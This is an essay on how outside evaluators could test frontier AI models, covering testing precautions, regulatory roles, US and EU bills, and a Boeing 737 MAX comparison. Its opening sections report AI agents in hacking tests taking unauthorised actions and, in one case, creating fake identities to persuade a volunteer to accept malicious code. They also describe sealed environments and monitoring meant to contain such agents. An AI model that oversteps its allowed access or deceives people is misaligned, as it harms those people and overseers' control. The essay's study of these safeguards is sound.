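Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, while collecting records for METR, which had agreed to investigate. The first search had missed a set of test runs that also had internet access. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. METR's agreement runs for eight weeks at first. Unlike the agreement for the Hugging Face investigation, it lets METR see records from outside the period of the incidents. Employees may also share confidential information with METR.

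#### What this asks of outside testers

UK AISI's accident in July had a different cause. The institute had deliberately given its agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters, because real attackers can download tools too. AISI traced 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions to Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent created fake identities to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code. Some instructions wrongly suggested that the task was impossible within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran.

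Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out what the company now asks of anyone who tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards:

- Run the test in a sealed environment with no internet access by default, and check the seal before every evaluation.
- Have the model try to escape first, under close human supervision.
- Confirm that each task has a solution, since agents tend to look elsewhere when a target is offline.
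- State which systems the model may attack, as an instruction. "You should not access the internet" still applies if a cable is in the wrong socket, whereas "You do not have internet access" becomes false.
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic as the test runs, and stop it if it goes out of bounds.

Most of this is ordinary laboratory discipline, and surprisingly little of it was standard before. But some of it makes the tests less realistic. A model in a sealed network can't fetch the tools that an attacker's model would use, so its score may be too low. A list of permitted targets also makes the test more obvious to the model. AISI's answer is to keep internet access available, with finer controls, but require staff to justify it each time.

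The precautions also cost money. Calder would need an engineer to build and attack the sealed environment, and someone on call while the tests ran, since some runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted more than 30 hours. A government institute can afford them more easily than a company with an annual income of $1.2 million.

Anthropic paused all outside hacking tests of its unreleased models after the incidents and has since resumed them under the new rules. The pause was sensible, but nobody outside the company could run those tests until Anthropic decided they were safe.

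## What part outside evaluators could play in official testing

Even a well-equipped outside team has no influence on a government's decision unless officials give it a role. Officials could give it no role, let it issue the certificate that determines the decision, or choose something in between.

| Role | What the outsider's finding does | Example or proposal |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing, because officials test alone | Benchmarking under Executive Order 14409, as written |
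| Adviser on test design | Shapes the test but not the verdict | Scale AI's chemistry benchmark |
| Second tester | Gives officials a reason to recheck their own result | Irregular's tests of Kimi K3, informally |
| Assessor | Supplies the main evidence for an official decision | The Federation of American Scientists' plan; experts appointed by the European Commission |
| Auditor required by law | Shows whether the developer obeyed the law | Illinois's SB 315, from 2028 |
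| Body licensed to certify | Can settle the matter, with officials supervising the body | The Great American AI Act draft comes closest |

An outsider can have influence even near the top of this table. Scale AI's benchmark helps determine which chemistry questions count as dangerous, although Scale has no control over what officials do with a model's score. Meta bought 49 percent of Scale in 2025, so a government using the benchmark should check that it doesn't happen to favor Meta's models.

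Irregular's work on Kimi K3 supported the British and American institutes' ranking, but no official decision depended on it. Moonshot had already released the model, so Irregular could test it without anyone's permission. A second tester for an unreleased model such as Osprey would need Northfield or the government to give it access.

### Assessors on the FedRAMP model

The Federation of American Scientists wants the Defense Department to name federally funded research centres as assessors under Executive Order 14409. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the US government's programme for checking the security of cloud services. In its traditional form, FedRAMP works like this:

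1. A cloud company finds a federal agency that wants to use its service. It may first have an accredited assessor check that the service is ready for a full review. ExecutiveGov's *FedRAMP PMO to Revamp Program's Cloud Tech Assessment Process* describes how this check replaced a review of documents by the programme's own staff.
2. The company writes a security plan, which explains how the service meets a published list of requirements.
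3. The assessor tests the service, tries to break into it and reports the weaknesses. The company lists the fixes it will make, with dates.
4. An official at the agency reads the file and decides whether to accept the remaining risk.
5. Other agencies can reuse the file, but each makes its own decision.
6. The company keeps scanning for new weaknesses, and an assessor tests the service again every year.

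The official in step 4 can reject a service that the assessor liked or accept one with known flaws. The assessor has influence because the official rarely repeats the tests.

Under this arrangement, a centre such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory would test Osprey and the NSA would decide whether to designate it. The Federation of American Scientists concedes that an extra assessor takes time and resources, but considers this manageable because the centres already have defence contracts, secure facilities and technical staff. It also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does.

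The research centres wouldn't take money from AI developers, which is an improvement on FedRAMP, where cloud companies hire and pay their own assessors.

In other respects AI testing is harder to fit into this procedure. FedRAMP assessors work from a public list of security requirements, and can check whether a service encrypts its data or records who logs in. Nobody has a similar list for testing whether a model can hack into a hospital's network. FedRAMP reviews have also often taken many months, and the order's window is 30 days, so a research centre would have to build its tests in advance and run them alongside the NSA's.

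### External evaluators in the European Union

In the EU, the developer appoints outside evaluators under the Code of Practice, and the Commission appoints them under Article 92 of the AI Act.

The Code's rule applies to each systemic risk separately. Northfield would need qualified outsiders to test Osprey's hacking ability, and perhaps a different team for biology, before it put the model on the market. Northfield would include their results in the Model Report it sends to the AI Office.

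The first exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one whose risks the developer has already assessed and found acceptable. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the old one on suitable benchmarks for that risk, apart from a negligible margin of error. An Osprey update that was better at hacking but no better at biology might therefore need new outside tests only for hacking. This saves effort, but it relies on quick benchmarks to decide when a slower, better test is unnecessary.

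A developer can also go without outside evaluators if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none who qualified. It must then allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Northfield would itself judge how much the lack of outside scrutiny should count against Osprey, although the AI Office can question its judgment.

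Under Article 92 of the Act, the AI Office can evaluate a model to check compliance when the developer's documents don't show whether it complies, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. The Commission may appoint experts, including members of the panel, to do this on its behalf, but they must be independent of every AI provider.

Calder, which gets a third of its income from Northfield, might meet the Code's requirements, but it would fail this one. The Commission can therefore use experts with no ties to developers to check the work of evaluators who do have ties. This seems sensible while independent teams are scarce. But the Commission will order the second check only if something prompts it to, and a reassuring Model Report is unlikely to do that.

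### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits. California and New York have no such requirement, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Most of the Illinois law takes effect in January 2027.

According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the duty to retain an auditor does not begin until 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. A company that qualified on 1 December 2027 would have until 29 February 2028 to do so. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have technical expertise in frontier AI safety.

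The audit covers the developer's compliance with the law and its internal controls for staying compliant, but it needn't include any test of a model. If a developer's framework promised ten attempts at each hacking task and staff made them, the auditor could report full compliance, even if a serious attacker would make a thousand. Illinois mainly requires auditors to establish that standards are being followed, while Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants independent assurance to establish that the standards are effective as well.

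That is still useful, because outsiders often can't tell whether a company's staff keep its promises. An auditor with access to test logs could find out.

#### The White House's December deadlines

Federal officials have also secured voluntary promises of audits. The six companies that signed the White House accord in September (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. There is no deadline for finishing the audits.

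Each company is to set up an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by the same day. Minimum internal standards for those controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors will start work a month before the companies have to finish the standards that the auditors would presumably check. If a company shared its draft during that month, its auditor could object to weak standards before they were final.

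### Licensed verifiers in the Great American AI Act

In June 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, circulated a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would require large developers to hire "independent verification organisations", private bodies licensed by CAISI's director. According to *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, the draft calls for audits twice a year. In exchange, states would be unable for three years to enforce laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models.

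The draft would also let the Commerce Secretary set minimum quality standards, according to *Great American AI Act Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026). This could fix the problem in Illinois, where a developer can comply perfectly with its own weak framework.

The draft doesn't require a licensed verifier's approval before release, so the verifier isn't quite a certifier. Under European medical device law, by contrast, manufacturers need certificates from private "notified bodies" before they can sell many of their products. Officials supervise those bodies but don't review every device. No law or federal proposal described here gives a private body that much authority over a frontier model.

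Anthropic has proposed a lighter arrangement in its own draft bill, which Politico obtained. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) reports that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department. Developers could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the results. That condition would stop Northfield from withholding Calder's fee after a bad report, but apparently not from hiring another evaluator the following year.

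Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, considers Anthropic's draft much weaker than the bill Trahan and Obernolte later wrote. Under the draft, the government could block a model only for a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. Hashim argues that this might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now.

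### Three federal bills

Three proposals before Congress in early December 2026 were more ambitious, though none is law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
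|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Form | Revised bill | Bill announced on 3 December | Discussion draft, released on 2 December |
| Who designates | Thresholds in the bill, which an official may raise (July version) | A Commerce regulator oversees "advanced AI models" | A Commerce regulator oversees "frontier models" |
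| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What a bad result allows | An emergency order against the model | Refusal of the approval needed for release | A block on release by the Commerce Secretary |

The comparison by Hashim and colleagues doesn't cover how models would be chosen under the MONITOR and SAFE bills, so the FRONTIER Act's numerical thresholds are the only clear criteria for designation.

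#### FRONTIER Act

The version that Trahan and Obernolte introduced in July would require only "very large" developers to have a verification organisation. Other large developers would need just a yearly compliance audit. Northfield would count as large but not "very large", so no licensed outsider would have to judge whether Osprey's safeguards were good enough.

Where the duty did apply, the verifier could see unredacted records at any time. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the verifier would judge whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is an odd question for a technical tester. Calder could measure how often Osprey breaks into a network, but it has no special insight into how many deaths better medical research would justify.

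A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary could then restrict the model:

- A provisional order could rest on a preliminary finding and would expire after 45 days.
- A final order would need a written finding and expire after 90 days, unless the Secretary made a fresh one.
- The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

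These limits would have corrected several faults in the letter that shut down Fable. The July version also makes this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. But the Fable letter relied on the danger of foreign military intelligence, and officials could argue that the rule doesn't cover such cases.

The revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards, according to Hashim and colleagues. Obernolte isn't formally a sponsor of it.

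#### MONITOR Act

Schiff's bill would create a true licensing system, because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues, like the think tanks that described a "de facto" licensing system, think the Trump administration already works this way, so the bill would in effect formalise its approach.

Under the MONITOR Act, verification organisations would do the testing, and they would matter more than under the FRONTIER Act. If a FRONTIER verifier noticed nothing wrong, the model would stay on sale, as it would have without a verifier. Under the MONITOR Act, a mistaken clean report could be the reason the government approved the model.

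#### SAFE AI Act

This draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them in-house or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards. Maloy described the bill as bringing in "an outside set of eyes" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs. The evaluators would be outside the developer but still part of the government, so they would be better at catching Northfield's mistakes than the Commerce Department's.

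CAISI could also enforce limits on how fast developers' models gain capabilities. Someone who visited only once a year would find that hard, which is a good reason to have someone on site.

Most of the measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately gain the power to halt models in an emergency. For more than a year, the Secretary could use that power without the evaluators and standards that are supposed to inform the decision, which would make reports from private testers unusually valuable.

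### The case for including outsiders

Supporters of a larger role for outsiders rely on four claims. Each is partly right, and each runs into practical trouble.

#### The government lacks skilled testers

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* calls for special hiring powers, competitive pay and sustained funding to help CAISI compete for staff. Outside groups already have people who can do the work. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of the non-profit Fathom says he expects a "competitive market of independent verifiers" to keep up with the technology better than fixed rules.

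However, that market barely exists. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects to a similar blueprint because it assumes private assessors who would have to start from scratch. The paper suggests that, with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent.

If six developers each needed two audits a year and each audit took one team three months, roughly three teams could do them all. A real programme would need more people, since experts in biological viruses are seldom also experts in software exploits, and some staff would have to be free for emergencies. But the government could still hire that many people directly if Congress funded it, and there would be too few of them to support much of a competitive market.

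The shortage is therefore a good reason to use outside evaluators now, while officials build their own teams, but a weaker reason to make private testing permanent.

#### A second tester catches mistakes

If the NSA's test misses a fifth of dangerous models, and a second tester also misses a fifth for unrelated reasons, the two together will miss only 4 percent.

A second tester helps less if it uses the same tasks as the first. If a flaw in those tasks hides the danger in 10 percent of dangerous models, both testers will miss those models. Together they would miss about 11 percent of dangerous models, although each alone still misses 20 percent. A second tester should therefore write its own tasks.

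This also reduces the risk of leaks. Sharing the NSA's classified tasks with a private company would give spies another place to steal them from, and the company's staff would need security clearances. If the outsider brought its own tasks, it would need only the model. Northfield would still worry about leaks of its weights and unreleased features, so the test might have to happen on its premises. According to an article in the trade publication MeriTalk, outside validators may handle very sensitive data, and their tools will have to meet strict federal cloud security requirements, often FedRAMP's moderate or high level. Few small non-profits could afford to meet those requirements.

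Adding a second tester also increases false alarms. If each tester wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless models, and a flag from either is enough to delay a release, nearly 10 percent of harmless models will be delayed. Officials can limit these delays by treating a disagreement as a reason for a few more days of testing. Waiting until day 29 to call the second tester would leave no time for this, so both tests should start on the first day.

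#### The public trusts outside evaluators more

A report from an evaluator with no stake in the result should be more believable than one from a developer or a politician, but only if the public can see who the evaluator was and what it found. If the report is secret, the public still has to trust officials who say they have read it.

Dependence on developers also weakens this claim, as dependence on factories did for the auditors in Gujarat. The July version of the FRONTIER Act has developers hire their own verifiers, and requires a yearly report on whether the verifiers remain independent of the AI industry. The report may reveal a lack of independence, but it doesn't remove the verifiers' incentive to please the developers that hire them.

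A favourable report can also help a developer avoid liability. After an accident, Northfield's lawyers could point to Calder's certificate as proof that the company had been careful. An early version of SB 813, a California bill from 2025, would have given developers certified by private bodies a defence against some lawsuits. That would give developers a strong reason to look for the easiest certificate to get. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that liability for severe harms, with no blanket exemption, is what would give a developer's other duties consequences. A court could still consider a certificate as evidence that the developer had taken some care, without treating it as a complete defence.

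#### Outside bodies outlast administrations

CAISI went through two directors in four months, and its senior officials now reportedly answer to the White House. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* asks whether the administration was predisposed to punish Anthropic, and warns that politicised decisions might let more dangerous models reach the market. A research centre with a five-year contract could keep the same tests and staff through political and leadership changes, so its results would stay comparable over time.

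Verifiers are harder to keep independent of politics when officials license them. Under the Great American AI Act draft, a director chosen by the Commerce Secretary would license the verifiers. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft takes that method of appointment from an earlier bipartisan bill. An administration might refuse to renew the licence of a verifier whose findings it disliked. Fixed terms, published reasons and a right of appeal would make this harder.

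A long contract would also keep a poor evaluator in place through a change of government, and after ten years of working inside the same companies, even a good evaluator may have grown too comfortable with their methods.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation shows what can happen when a regulator relies on others for safety checks. Under a system called Organization Designation Authorization, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets employees of aircraft makers approve parts of a design on its behalf. About 1,500 people had this role at Boeing, which paid their salaries, and a few dozen FAA staff supervised them.

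The 737 MAX had new flight-control software, MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a reading from a single sensor. False readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, and 346 people died.

#### What investigators found

The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), a panel of American and foreign aviation authorities, concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. Boeing had made the software much more powerful during development. The Transportation Department's inspector general (2020) found that FAA flight-test staff knew of the change but key certification engineers didn't.

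The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) reported that in a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and considered the result catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA. It also cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 percent of the responding employees who acted for the FAA perceived undue pressure.

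Delegation was only one cause. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the aircraft might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime without a fix. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying, and the second crash followed three months later. Officials had good evidence by then and failed to act on it, and a government that received an alarming report on an AI model could make the same mistake.

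#### Where the likeness holds and where it fails

The MCAS changes are the closest parallel to AI, because officials may also keep relying on a report about a model after the developer has changed the model. Developers should therefore have to report major changes, and assessors should have to retest after them.

The survey is weaker evidence about outside evaluators, because the people who felt pressure were Boeing employees. They resemble a developer's in-house testers more than they do MIT Lincoln Laboratory or Calder. Calder is less exposed to pressure because Northfield can't reassign Calder's staff, though it can still end Calder's contract. The 737 MAX case counts most against letting developers certify themselves, and hardly at all against using experts whom a government appoints and pays.

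Other differences make delegation riskier for AI. Aircraft engineers have detailed standards and decades of accident records, so an official can ask a delegate a fairly precise question. AI evaluators are still working out what to measure. A plane crash is also obvious, and in the United States an agency separate from the FAA investigates it. If an evaluator wrongly cleared a model that later helped criminals, investigators might never trace the crime back to the evaluator's mistake.

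After the crashes, Congress kept delegation but passed a law in December 2020 that gave the FAA more control over who could act for it. The law also requires the FAA to review and validate assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates certain findings on critical design features. Under a similar rule for AI, outsiders could run familiar tests, while officials would be the first to examine any new kind of ability. Officials would need testers skilled enough to recognise one, so a government that delegated most of the work would still need its own team.
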